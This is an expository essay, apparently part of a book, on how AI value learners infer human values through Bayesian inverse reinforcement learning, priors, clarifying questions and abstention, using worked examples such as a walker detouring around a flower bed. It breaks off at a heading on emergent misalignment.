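
Suppose a path runs through a private flower bed. Walking the path requires 1 unit of effort, and the detour around the bed requires 3. A walker takes the detour. The learner assigns equal prior probability to four reward functions for the walker: no penalty, a penalty of 5 for trampling flowers, a penalty of 5 for trespassing, or both penalties.

With α = 1, a walker who minds neither would take the detour with probability

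$$\frac{e^{-3}}{e^{-3} + e^{-1}} \approx 0.12$$

If the walker minds one of the two, the path is worth −6 and the probability of the detour rises to about 0.95. If the walker minds both, the path is worth −11 and the detour is almost certain.

| What the walker minds | Chance of a detour | Before | After 1 detour | After 5 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
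| Flowers only | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Trespass only | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Both | 0.9997 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.85 |

These figures depend on the sum in the denominator of the likelihood, which Choi and Kim's *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* writes out in full. Ramachandran and Amir absorb this sum into a constant when they compute the posterior. The detour is informative here because it shows that the walker rejected the path. With a constant denominator, the learner would learn nothing from the detour, since it is worth −3 under all four reward functions.

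Five walks are enough to rule out the hypothesis that the walker cares about neither flowers nor trespass. But no number of walks like these can separate "flowers only" from "trespass only", because every path the walker avoided was both planted and private. "Do not deceive" and "do not harm" tie for the same reason.

The learner grows more confident in "both" because a walker with a single penalty would give in and take the path about once in 21 walks, so a long run without a lapse suggests a stronger motive. If the walker crosses the bed on the fifty-first morning, the probability of "both" falls from 0.85 to 0.04. The learner draws a large conclusion from a small change in behaviour, and that conclusion is only as reliable as its assumption about how people make mistakes.

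The learner has to predict what the walker would do at a bare private lot, where crossing still saves 2 units of effort but there are no flowers. After five walks, it gives a probability of 0.69 to the walker minding trespass. Much of that probability comes from the prior. If the learner had started with 0.4 on "flowers only" and 0.1 on "trespass only", leaving the other two hypotheses at 0.25 each, the same five walks would give 0.51. With those two numbers swapped, they would give 0.88. More walks around the flower bed would not settle which prior was better.

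### Sampling a large space of rewards

Four reward functions are easy to compare by hand, but a world with 100 states has 100 rewards to estimate, and each can take many values. Ramachandran and Amir's program, PolicyWalk, handles this by taking a random walk through the possible reward functions. At each step it changes the current function slightly and compares the posterior probabilities of the new and old versions. It always accepts a more probable version, and it accepts a less probable one with a probability equal to the new version's posterior probability divided by the old one's. In the long run the program visits each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability, so the average of the visited functions approximates the posterior mean.

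The slow part is computing the best policy for each new reward function. PolicyWalk keeps the best policy from the previous step and recomputes it only when some other action has become better. In tests on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, the method recovered rewards and policies closer to the truth than those from an earlier algorithm by Ng and Russell. The demonstrators in these tests were imperfect. One had not finished learning its task, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead.

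Computation has remained a problem. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that likelihoods built on Q-values take a lot of computation and can lead to irrational updates. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a sampler that has much simpler steps and scales better than PolicyWalk. Faster sampling gives a learner a more accurate estimate of its uncertainty, but it can't break the tie between flowers and trespass, because that tie exists even in the exact posterior.

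### When watching in other places helps

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two reasons why behaviour fails to identify a reward function. One, which they call representational, is that adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, never changes which behaviour is best, so a learner can ignore this ambiguity.

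In the Bayesian version, the units affect the likelihood, but only in combination with α. A walker with α = 2 and penalties half as large, including those for effort, would behave exactly like the one in the example. The learner therefore can't distinguish a careful person with mild preferences from a careless person with strong ones unless it fixes either α or the size of the penalties in advance.

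A reward function that gives everything the same score makes every behaviour optimal. As Amin and Singh note, no set of observations can rule it out if the learner only checks whether the behaviour was optimal. Under the exponential likelihood, repeated choices are evidence against it, because someone indifferent to everything would take the detour only half of the time, and would take it five times in a row with a probability of about 0.03.

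The second kind of ambiguity is experimental, and it does affect decisions. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest route to a square x. The agent may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, and happen to pass through it whenever that doesn't lengthen the route. Moving the walls can help distinguish these possibilities. In one rearranged maze, the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, which shows roughly how much it values each.

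The walker's values are ambiguous in this second way. A thousand more mornings at the original bed could not resolve the ambiguity, but two observations in the right places can largely resolve it. If the learner, after the five walks, sees the walker go around a bare private lot, the probability of "flowers only" drops from 0.31 to 0.05. If the walker then cuts through a public flower bed, the probability of "trespass only" rises to 0.93.

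Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can build any environment can identify the whole reward function, apart from its units, with a few experiments. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by having the agent choose between pairs of states. The experimenter then has the agent choose between getting each remaining state for certain and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, because one environment can test many states at once.

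Real experimenters have far less freedom, so Amin and Singh also studied mazes in which they could only add or remove walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. The best method that used a single maze misjudged the reward of some square by more than 5. When the set of environments is restricted, they propose choosing each new environment to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. They prove that this needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible strategy.

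Most moral situations can't be arranged as experiments. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) consider a learner that can't choose its tasks. Each task has its own known goal, such as parking a car, but the person's values, such as courtesy to other drivers, are the same in every task and unknown to the learner. The learner proposes what to do. If the proposal is bad enough to surprise the person, such as parking so that the neighbours are boxed in, the person demonstrates something better.

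The learner keeps a region of possible values and acts on its centre. Each surprise cuts away at least the half of the region that favoured the rejected proposal, and the learner encloses what remains in a new, smaller region. With d unknown values and a tolerance of ε, the number of surprises is at most of the order of

$$d^2 \log(d/\varepsilon)$$

This holds even if an adversary picks the tasks, but the learner may never identify the values. If it only works near private flower beds, it can copy the detour for years without surprising anyone or learning about trespass. When it reaches a bare lot, it may make one of its permitted mistakes.

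That tradeoff seems acceptable when mistakes do little harm and someone checks each proposal before the learner carries it out. It is less attractive when one mistake could do serious damage, because the bound limits how many mistakes the learner makes but not how bad they are. The checker also has to be reliable, because if they miss a bad proposal, the method doesn't count it as a mistake and the learner gets no correction.

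### Choosing one reward function

To act, a learner often reduces the posterior to a single reward function. The most obvious choice is the most probable one, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Another is the mean, which gives each state its average reward over the posterior.

The most probable reward function and the mean reward function can recommend different actions. For example, after five walks, the learner that began with 0.4 on "flowers only" and 0.1 on "trespass only" has "flowers only" as its most probable reward function, at 0.49. That function has no penalty for trespass, so a learner following it would cross the bare lot. The mean gives trespass a penalty of 0.51 × 5, or about 2.6. This makes crossing worth −3.6 and going around worth −3, so a learner following the mean would go around.

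The mean gives the more sensible answer here. The learner's probability that the walker minds trespass is slightly above one half, and crossing would risk a penalty of 5 to save 2. Using only the most probable reward function ignores that risk, because the probability that the walker minds trespass is split between two hypotheses, "trespass only" and "both".

Ramachandran and Amir prove that this holds generally. The value of any fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards, so its average value over the posterior equals its value under the average reward. Planning with the mean reward therefore minimizes the expected loss if the posterior is right. They add that for estimating the rewards themselves, the median is better if errors count in proportion to their size, while the mean minimizes the expected squared error.

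Choi and Kim object that the posterior mean can produce a policy that contradicts the demonstrator's behaviour. In their example, five states form a chain, with a reward of 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right end. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other jumps back to the left end. The demonstrator always tries to move right, which is optimal. Even with priors centred on the true rewards, the policy derived from the posterior mean jumps in the leftmost state and so stays there. With a uniform prior, it jumps in both of the two leftmost states. The MAP estimate reproduces the demonstrator's policy in both cases.

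Their experiments on larger grids mostly support the MAP estimate. In seven of the eight settings where both methods used the same likelihood and prior and produced a result, the MAP policy lost less value than the policy from the mean. But with a uniform prior, the mean was closer to the true reward weights in all four comparisons. A learner can therefore be closer to the right values and still behave worse if its errors change its decisions.

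The objection is weaker than it looks. The reward functions that make a given policy optimal are defined by a set of linear inequalities, so any average of them also makes that policy optimal. If the learner were certain that the demonstrator never errs, its posterior mean could not contradict the demonstrator. The contradiction arises because the likelihood allows for mistakes, which leaves some probability on reward functions under which the demonstrator acted badly. A real person might have acted badly, but when the demonstrator is optimal, as in the chain, the learner has allowed for too much error.

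Ramachandran and Amir point out that the MAP estimate also has a weakness, because the posterior often has several separate peaks and the highest may hold only a little of the total probability. After five walks with equal priors, "both" is the most probable description of the walker but still has a 61% chance of being wrong.

Many algorithms that appear to have no prior assume one implicitly. Choi and Kim show that several well-known methods are equivalent to computing a maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate under some prior and likelihood. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, for example, corresponds to a uniform prior. A designer who uses one of these methods therefore adopts an inductive bias.

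### The search for a neutral prior

Since the prior can determine how the learner judges new cases, it would help to have one that favours no behaviour. The usual candidate is a uniform prior, which treats every reward between −1 and 1 as equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, show that this prior can still make some behaviours more likely than others. In one of their examples, with four possible policies, it gives one policy a probability of 1/6 instead of 1/4 when the agent values future rewards almost as much as present ones.

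They replace this with a prior that makes each policy equally likely in the environment where the demonstrations took place. The learner then averages all the reward functions that explain the behaviour to get a "reward centroid". If the demonstrator never errs, this centroid gives the demonstrated action a score of 1 and every other action a score of 0 in each situation the learner has seen.

This rule is easy to compute and needs no sampling, but it generalizes very cautiously, repeating what the demonstrator did wherever it can. In one simulation, Lazzati and Metelli reversed the controls of a grid world so that the "right" action moved the agent left, and the learner still tried to replay the demonstrated actions. Their algorithm gives every action the same score in situations the learner has no data on, so at the bare lot it would have no preference for going around unless one route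 led back to situations it has data on.

The new prior is also neutral only in the original environment. Lazzati and Metelli prove that it can favour one policy over another once the environment changes, which is when a value learner needs it.

The flower bed example shows why this is hard to avoid. With equal weights on the four reward functions, the learner expects a detour before seeing any walks, because three of the four favour it. To be neutral about the private flower bed, the learner could give 1/2 to "neither" and 1/6 to each of the others. But then the probability that the walker minds trespass is only 1/3, so the learner expects the walker to cross the bare lot. To be neutral about the private bed, the bare lot and a public flower bed, it would have to give 1/2 to "neither", 1/2 to "both", and nothing to "flowers only" or "trespass only". That prior assumes that the two concerns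 always go together, but whether they do is what the learner was trying to find out.

A designer is therefore better off deliberately choosing a prior's assumptions about values than looking for a prior that has none. The assumptions could come, for instance, from surveys of how people feel about gardens and property lines.

### Values and mistakes

All of this assumes that people mostly choose what they consider good and that their errors are random, but real errors follow patterns. If the walker has never noticed the path, we can't learn from five detours whether they care about flowers or property. A learner that allowed a 10% chance of this would still give "neither" a probability of about 0.04 after five walks, instead of about 0.00001. If the walker decided once and then followed a habit, the five walks provide only as much evidence as the first, so the probability of "neither" is also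 about 0.04.

A more ambitious learner would infer people's errors along with their values. Armstrong and Mindermann prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a learner can't do this from behaviour alone, even if it prefers simple explanations. They describe a person by a reward function R and a "planner" p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and biases. The pair (p, R) fits the person's policy π when p(R) = π.

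For any reward function, some planner produces the observed behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output the observed policy. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no values. Choosing a cautious policy does not protect the learner either, since for any policy there is some reward function under which that policy's loss is at least half of the worst possible loss.

A simplicity prior might be expected to help, as it does with many problems of this kind. But some absurd pairs are also very simple:

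| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the walker |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores rewards and outputs the observed behaviour | Zero for everything | Goes around by reflex and values nothing |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Values each observed action for its own sake |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Hates every action and always picks the worst |
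| The real planner, applied to the negated reward | The real reward, negated | Loves trampling and trespass but reliably acts against both |

The proof compares lengths of programs. A short program can take any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour, including the true pair, run the planner on the reward function to get the behaviour, and then build one of the first three pairs from it. These pairs are therefore at most a fixed number of bits longer than the true pair. Negating the planner and the reward function also takes only a few bits, so the fourth pair is about as simple as the true one. All of these pairs predict exactly the same behaviour, so no observation can favour the true pair over the others.

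The result depends on the language used, as any comparison of description lengths does. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to languages in which operations such as negation are short, which seems fair.

They also conjecture, but do not prove, that the true pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, in which case a simplicity prior would favour the wrong answer. Their evidence is that a full account of human irrationality needs a great deal of detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, and even within one person. Even without the conjecture, their proven result shows that simplicity alone cannot identify anyone's values.

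This is a worse problem than the one Amin and Singh solved. Their experiments work because they assume the agent always acts optimally. Someone who hated flowers and always chose the worst option would behave like a flower lover in every maze. The exponential likelihood has the same ambiguity. If α becomes −1 and every reward changes sign, including the costs of effort, the probabilities at the flower bed stay the same. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning assumes from the start that α is positive, and only this assumption rules out the conclusion that the walker loves trampling.

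### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

Some critics reply that the same reasoning would make physics impossible, a conclusion nobody draws. Physicists divide the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions, and one could also divide it absurdly, for example with a "law" that lists everything that ever happens.

The comparison is fair as far as prediction goes, because an absurd division makes the same predictions as a sensible one. But an assistant also takes the reward function out of the pair and pursues it by its own, more effective means. The negated pair correctly predicts every detour the walker makes, yet an assistant that acted on its reward function would trample as many private flower beds as it could.

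Armstrong and Mindermann still propose a way to learn values. People constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and these judgements often agree. Behaviour alone can't justify these judgements, so people must share some assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and suggest giving a learner a small set of them so that it can infer the rest from data.

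One possible assumption is that people choose well apart from random noise, but this is too strong because it makes a repeated mistake look like a preference. Some researchers have instead modelled particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and inferred them together with the person's preferences. A more flexible approach starts with a noisily rational model of how the person plans and adjusts it to fit their systematic errors. It assumes only that people are roughly rational, which is enough to exclude the negated walker.

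More detailed observation would not remove the need for such assumptions. Commenting on a post by Armstrong, Steven Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of the human brain would help. He guessed that Armstrong would say no, unless there were also a function that took a snapshot of the brain and returned the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. Writing that function would mean deciding what counts as a preference and what as a bias.

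A teacher's verdict can provide some of the information missing from behaviour. Suppose the walker crosses the flower bed on the fifty-first morning and then apologizes to the owner for a mistake made in a hurry. From the crossing alone, the learner would almost rule out the possibility that the walker minds both trampling flowers and trespassing. The apology gives it a reason to treat the crossing as a lapse and keep its earlier view. To use the apology this way, the learner has to assume that people's regrets usually reflect their values. That is itself a normative assumption, and it fails when somebody apologizes only to be polite.

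## Deciding what to do when the surviving rules disagree

Knowing how probable each rule is doesn't settle what a learner should do. Suppose someone asks an assistant to tell a white lie by praising a dull speech. After learning from acts A and B under strong sampling, the assistant assigns a probability of 0.5 to "do not harm by deceiving" and 0.25 to each broad rule. Only one of the broad rules forbids the lie, so the probability that it is wrong is p = 0.25.

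The best choice also depends on the stakes. Let b be the benefit of the lie if it is permitted, and c its cost if it is wrong. Refusing is worth 0. The assistant can also ask someone who knows the answer, which costs q in time and attention, and then tell the lie only if it is permitted. On average,

$$\text{act} = (1-p)b - pc, \qquad \text{refuse} = 0, \qquad \text{ask} = (1-p)b - q$$

With b = 1, c = 10 and q = 0.2, telling the lie is worth 0.75 − 2.5 = −1.75, and asking is worth 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.55. The table compares four ways of responding for a serious wrong and a milder one.

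| Response | If a wrong lie costs 10 | If a wrong lie costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the most probable rule | tells the lie (−1.75) | tells the lie (0.25) |
| Average over the rules, without asking | refuses (0) | tells the lie (0.25) |
| Guard against the worst surviving rule | refuses (0) | refuses (0) |
| Ask | asks (0.55) | asks (0.55) |

A learner that follows the most probable rule tells the lie however much harm a mistake would do. One that averages over the rules takes that harm into account and lies only if p is below b/(b + c), which is 1/11 when c is 10. A learner that guards against the worst outcome ignores the probabilities and refuses if any surviving rule condemns the lie. Asking does best in both columns because it keeps most of the benefit without the risk. It still depends on averaging, since the learner needs the same average to work out how much a question would help.

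### When a question is worth its cost

Asking is better than acting when q is less than pc, and better than refusing when q is less than (1 − p)b. Both conditions hold by a wide margin for the white lie, but changing p or c can reverse the decision.

| Chance that the act is wrong (p) | Cost if wrong (c) | Act | Refuse | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10 | −1.75 | 0 | 0.55 | ask |
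| 0.25 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.55 | ask |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.55 | act |
| 0.05 | 10 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.75 | ask |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.79 | act |
| 0.90 | 10 | −8.90 | 0 | −0.10 | refuse |

At p = 0.25, acting is best when c is below 0.8. At c = 10, it is best when p is below 0.02. If p is above 0.8, the lie is so unlikely to be permitted that asking isn't worthwhile.

People may reason in a similar way. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that they ask clarifying questions when their best action risks turning out much worse than what they would do if they knew everything. For the white lie, the best action without asking is to refuse, which on average does 0.75 worse than acting with full knowledge.

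The calculation for a single lie understates the value of asking, because the answer also settles later cases of the same kind. A 1% risk of a loss of 10 doesn't justify asking about one lie, but it does if the learner expects to face three such lies.

A more serious problem is that a learner with a badly mistaken p won't ask. After ten cases, the learner that treated court records as a random sample of wrongs put the chance that a white lie is wrong at about 0.2%. It would ask only if the harm from a wrong lie were greater than about 100, so it goes ahead without asking in most cases where the answer would have corrected it.

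### Choosing the question

In the toy problem, a learner can find the true rule with at most two questions, provided that rule is one of the three on the shortlist. It can first ask about the white lie. If the answer is "wrong", only "do not deceive" survives. If the answer is "permitted", the other two rules remain, and asking about the open shove decides between them.

All three rules permit moving the bin, so the learner would assign zero value to asking about it, even if the teacher would have answered "wrong". *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives the general principle that a question has no positive information value if the answer can't change the learner's beliefs, its authority to act or the value of its options. But the three rules agree here because the learner was restricted to conjunctions, so their agreement doesn't show that the question is useless.

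In *On the Discrimination Power and Effective Utilization of Active Learning Measures*, Rodler (2017) describes a question by how it divides the surviving rules into those that predict "yes", those that predict "no" and those that predict neither. A useful question has at least one rule on each side, so either answer eliminates at least one rule. Rules that predict neither answer weaken a question because they survive whatever the teacher replies. If all questions take the same effort to answer, a sensible policy is to choose one that splits the probability between "yes" and "no" as evenly as possible. Halving the number of rules each time reduces a thousand to one in about ten questions.

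Each contested act in the toy problem splits the probability 0.25 to 0.75, and the learner needs 1.75 questions on average. It can lower the average to 1.5 by asking about the rule itself: "Is an act wrong only if it involves both deceit and harm?" That question splits the probability evenly. But an even split doesn't always make learning fast. With all 32 rules, every question about an unseen act splits the rules evenly, and the learner still has to ask about all five acts.

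An informative question can also be the wrong one for the decision at hand. When the assistant is deciding whether to praise the speech, asking about the white lie and asking about the shove are equally informative about which rule is true, but asking about the lie is worth 0.55 and asking about the shove is worth much less. If the shove turns out to be wrong, which has a probability of 0.25, the assistant learns that the lie is permitted. Otherwise, the chance that the lie is wrong rises to one third and the assistant refuses. Asking only about the shove is therefore worth 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05.

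*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, an assistant built on this principle. REVOIR uses a language model to list several things the user might want and weight them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answer to each possible question, and asks only if the expected result, minus a penalty for asking, is better than acting at once. On a test of household planning, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences. An assistant fine-tuned by the test's designers to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about 6 points better than a version that always asked.

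When users could easily correct the assistant, REVOIR often found no advantage in asking first. That makes sense for a misread question or a badly planned breakfast, where a correction keeps c small, but a correction can't undo an injury. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that ordinary reasoning models asked for fewer clarifications when given more reasoning effort, so more thinking didn't by itself make them better at noticing when to ask.

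These results are encouraging, but language models simulated the users, and real people are less patient and less consistent. REVOIR's questions also can't cover an interpretation that its model never lists.

### Answering only when every rule agrees

A learner that has no reliable probabilities can still abstain. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, study a learner that answers only when every rule in the version space gives the same verdict. If the true rule is in the version space, this learner never makes a mistake, because it answers only when the true rule agrees. In the toy problem, this learner judged four of the eight kinds of act.

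They prove that no other learner that guarantees zero errors can answer more cases. Suppose another learner answers a case on which two surviving rules disagree. Either rule might be the true one, so the answer could be wrong. For the same reason, a learner that answers whenever its confidence passes some threshold can't guarantee zero errors.

The price is in how much the learner leaves unanswered. For a finite class H of rules and a finite set X of kinds of case, the share of new cases it answers after m examples is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at least

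$$1 - \frac{1}{m}\left(\ln 2 \cdot \min\{|H|, |X|\} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

For the 28 conjunctions and eight kinds of act, 86 examples guarantee 90% coverage with 95% confidence, not many more than the 64 that limited a learner's error rate to 10% if it always answered. With 21 features, a learner that always answers needs 261 examples for a 10% error rate, but this formula requires about 14.5 million to guarantee that a learner that never errs will answer 90% of cases. Some classes of rules need far fewer, but El-Yaniv and Wiener show that no formula covering every finite class can do much better.

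When the class of possible rules is infinite, there may be no guarantee that the learner will answer any new case. Suppose the points lie on two facing arcs and a straight line separates them into two groups. However many points the learner has seen, the surviving lines still disagree about every new point, so the learner answers nothing. This matters for value learning because a rule that adds up weighted reasons for and against an act also draws a line of this kind. Linear rules do have useful proven guarantees when the cases come from less awkward distributions.

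Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, count abstentions differently. Their learner can say "I don't know" and be told the correct verdict, but every other answer must be accurate, even if an adversary picks the cases. If the class of rules H is finite and the verdicts are correct, the learner abstains at most |H| − 1 times, because each verdict it receives after abstaining eliminates at least one surviving rule. For the three rules on the shortlist, the limit is again two abstentions.

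In one example of a restricted class of rules, one patron of a bar starts fights and another prevents them, and the learner has to predict whether a given group of patrons will fight. Ten patrons can form 1,024 groups, but there are only 90 ways to assign the two roles, so the learner says "I don't know" at most 89 times.

For conjunctions of n features, Li and colleagues report that a learner forbidden to make mistakes may need to abstain on the order of 2^(n/2) times, or roughly 1,400 times with 21 features. A learner allowed to guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes, or 22 in this case, if it assumes that a case falls outside the concept whenever it is unsure. When the concept is "permitted act", each of those mistakes is an unnecessary refusal. Guessing this way seems much better wherever refusing is harmless, although someone has to tell the learner each time that it could have gone ahead.

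These guarantees require the true rule to be in the class and the verdicts to be correct. Otherwise a learner can answer every case and still be wrong. For example, once the verdict on the open shove had ruled out every rule except "do not harm", the learner would have been wrong about surgery.

In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011) show that, under certain conditions, a learner that abstains on some cases can match the best rule in its class on the rest, even if no rule in the class is perfect. Doing this exactly is computationally very hard, so in practice they approximate it. The best conjunction may also be a poor moral rule, in which case matching it would be of little value.

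### When the new cases are unlike the old ones

Coverage guarantees usually assume that new cases resemble the examples, but this assumption fails if an agent seeks out gaps in its rules. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) drops the assumption and allows an adversary who knows everything about the learner's chosen rule to pick the new cases. In return, the learner may abstain, and it sees the whole batch of new cases, without verdicts, before it answers any of them.

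The Rejectron algorithm first picks a rule that fits the examples. It then looks for another rule that agrees with the first on all the examples but disagrees with it on many cases in the batch. It abstains on the cases where the two disagree, and repeats the search until it finds no such rule. The learner has to see the whole batch because an adversary who has found one mistake can repeat it a thousand times, and the learner can notice the repetition only if it sees those cases together. For example, an agent that had discovered open shoves would produce a suspicious number of them.

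If the rules are conjunctions over 21 features, 100,000 labelled examples and a batch of the same size are enough for a useful bound. With 95% confidence, the learner gives wrong answers on at most about 9% of the batch and abstains on at most about 9% of ordinary cases, meaning fresh cases from the same source as the examples. In a small experiment, a learner trained on lower-case letters was tested on a mixture that included capitals. A version of the method was highly accurate on the letters it answered, and most of the letters it rejected were capitals or had been chosen by an adversary.

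The method sets no absolute limit on how often the learner abstains on unusual cases, and if everything in the batch is new, the learner may have to abstain on all of it. The method also needs the true rule to stay the same between training and use, which can fail when laws or customs change. Goldwasser and colleagues add that abstentions may fall unevenly on different groups of people, and that collecting more varied examples is then better than using their method. Because the method needs a batch of cases, it suits a nightly review of decisions better than an assistant that has to answer immediately.

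An agent that faces one case after another can ask for help instead. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider an agent for which a single mistake may be irreparable. At each step it can act or ask a mentor, who shows what they would do. The goal is to avoid catastrophe at every step, so the agent maximizes the product of its chances of doing so rather than the sum of its rewards.

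Without further assumptions about the mentor, some situations force any agent to either keep asking the mentor for help at a steady rate forever or almost certainly cause a catastrophe that the mentor would avoid. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn when mistakes were harmless, the agent can become nearly as safe as the mentor, though this approach never makes it safer. Over a long enough period, its total extra risk compared with the mentor and its rate of asking both approach zero.

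The result also assumes that what the mentor does in one case is nearly as safe in a similar one. This assumption is less reliable in morality, where one feature can change the verdict. The white lie differs from the lie about the brakes only in harm. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) has a similar weakness. It studies an agent that has no mentor and abstains when a case is too far from familiar ones. That rule is reasonable for a robot on strange terrain, but a learner that has seen two deceptions may not abstain on a white lie, because it resembles them.

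### Planning for the worst reward function

Abstaining is harder for a system that plans sequences of actions, because it has to do something at every step. It can instead choose a plan that is tolerable under every reward function it considers plausible.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply this to reward functions that a designer has written down. They treat the written function as evidence about what the designer wanted in the environments they had in mind, and not as the final word. In their example, a designer expects a robot to cross dirt and grass, and the written reward function ignores lava. Any score for lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the robot can't infer from the designer's silence that lava is fine. It samples reward functions that fit the evidence and looks for

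$$\max_{\text{route}} \; \min_{R \,\in\, \text{sample}} R(\text{route})$$

When the surviving rules disagree, a cautious robot takes the route with the best worst-case score under those rules. In simulated worlds where 5% of the squares were lava, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the written reward function literally.

Another version of the experiment closely resembles the case of the three acts. Two sensors always agreed about the terrain in training, but in the new world some squares registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The literal robot relied on whichever sensor its reward function used. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognized, much as a learner could choose only acts that every surviving rule permits.

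Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose the worst case because, as the previous section described, planning with the average reward ignores how uncertain the robot is. That isn't always a fault, since an average still gives full weight to a 25% chance of losing 10, which is why the averaging learner refused the white lie. Planning for the worst case, however, gives a rule the same influence whether its probability is 25% or one in a million.

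Guarding against the worst case makes the result depend heavily on which rules the learner lists. With the three surviving prohibitions, the learner permits two of the eight kinds of act, the borrowed ladder and the moved bin, but with all 32 rules it permits only the ladder. It becomes more cautious as its language gets richer, even though the examples are the same. If the language leaves out the true rule, the worst case on the list may also be much better than the real one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also acknowledge that their robot would avoid good surprises, such as "a giant pot of gold", as well as bad ones.

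Sometimes every option is wrong under at least one surviving rule. Suppose one rule assigns a penalty of 10 to operating on a consenting patient, while another assigns the same penalty to withholding the operation. A learner that compares options only by their worst cases has no preference between operating and withholding, even if it is 99% sure that it should operate.

The choice of zero point also matters more than it should. In the white lie example, refusing is worth 0 under every rule, so its worst case is 0, while the worst case of lying is −10. The same preferences can be written with lying worth 0 under every rule, which makes refusing worth −1 if the lie is permitted and 10 if it is wrong. The worst case is then −1 for refusing and 0 for lying, so the learner tells the lie. Comparing averages avoids this problem because the shift changes both averages by the same amount. Hadfield-Menell's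 team tried several reference points and got the best results by comparing each route with typical conditions in training, but they expected the best choice to vary with the situation.

A learner can compromise by averaging over only the worst outcomes. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) mentions work by Brown and colleagues that does this with a measure called conditional value-at-risk. Suppose the white lie has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, in which case its value is −10. A learner that considers only the worst case refuses to tell it. One that averages over the worst tenth of the probability values the lie at 0.89 and tells it. If the chance is instead one in four, the lie is wrong in all of the worst tenth, so the second learner also refuses. This seems a better form of caution than considering only the worst case, although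 the designer has to decide how large a share to average over.

### When the people asked are wrong or divided

So far the person who answers has always known the true rule. Suppose instead that they give the wrong verdict with probability e. Asking is then worth

$$(1-p)(1-e)b - pec - q$$

For the white lie, again with c = 10, an error rate of 10% lowers the value of asking from 0.55 to about 0.23. An error rate of 20% lowers it to −0.10, so the assistant does better to refuse without asking. The break-even point is about 17%. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, describes the corresponding rule for a system that can hand over a decision entirely. The system should do so when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus a penalty for the query.

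The assistant could ask three people and follow the majority. If each person errs 20% of the time, independently, the majority errs about 10% of the time. But asking three questions subtracts 0.6, so consulting three people about a single lie has a net value of −0.19. If the assistant expects ten such lies, the same three answers have a net value of about 3.5. Consulting three people therefore makes more sense for setting a general policy than for deciding about one speech.

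Asking more people doesn't help if they all make the same errors. It also doesn't help in the same way if they disagree because their values differ. If 60% of people think white lies are permitted and 40% think they are wrong, a larger survey would measure the split more accurately, but it wouldn't make either answer correct. If a learner puts all their verdicts into one version space, that space will be empty, because no rule can both permit and condemn the same lie.

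The assistant could instead keep a separate version space for each person. It could then predict that the speaker would welcome the praise and that someone in the audience would object. But it would still need a way to decide whose verdict should govern what it says, and it wouldn't find one by asking more about each person's values.

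## How widely fine-tuned language models spread the values they are taught

Developers usually teach a language model values by fine-tuning it on examples of the answers they want, rather than by listing rules and giving each a probability. For each example, training slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the example answer more probable. After enough adjustments, the model gives similar answers to similar questions. It also answers every other question, including contested cases, unless it has learned to abstain or ask.

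A fine-tuned model is a value learner with an inductive bias that nobody explicitly specified. The bias comes from the text the model was trained on before fine-tuning, its architecture and the training procedure. Researchers have to measure it by fine-tuning a model on one kind of example and testing it on others.

### Emergent misalignment

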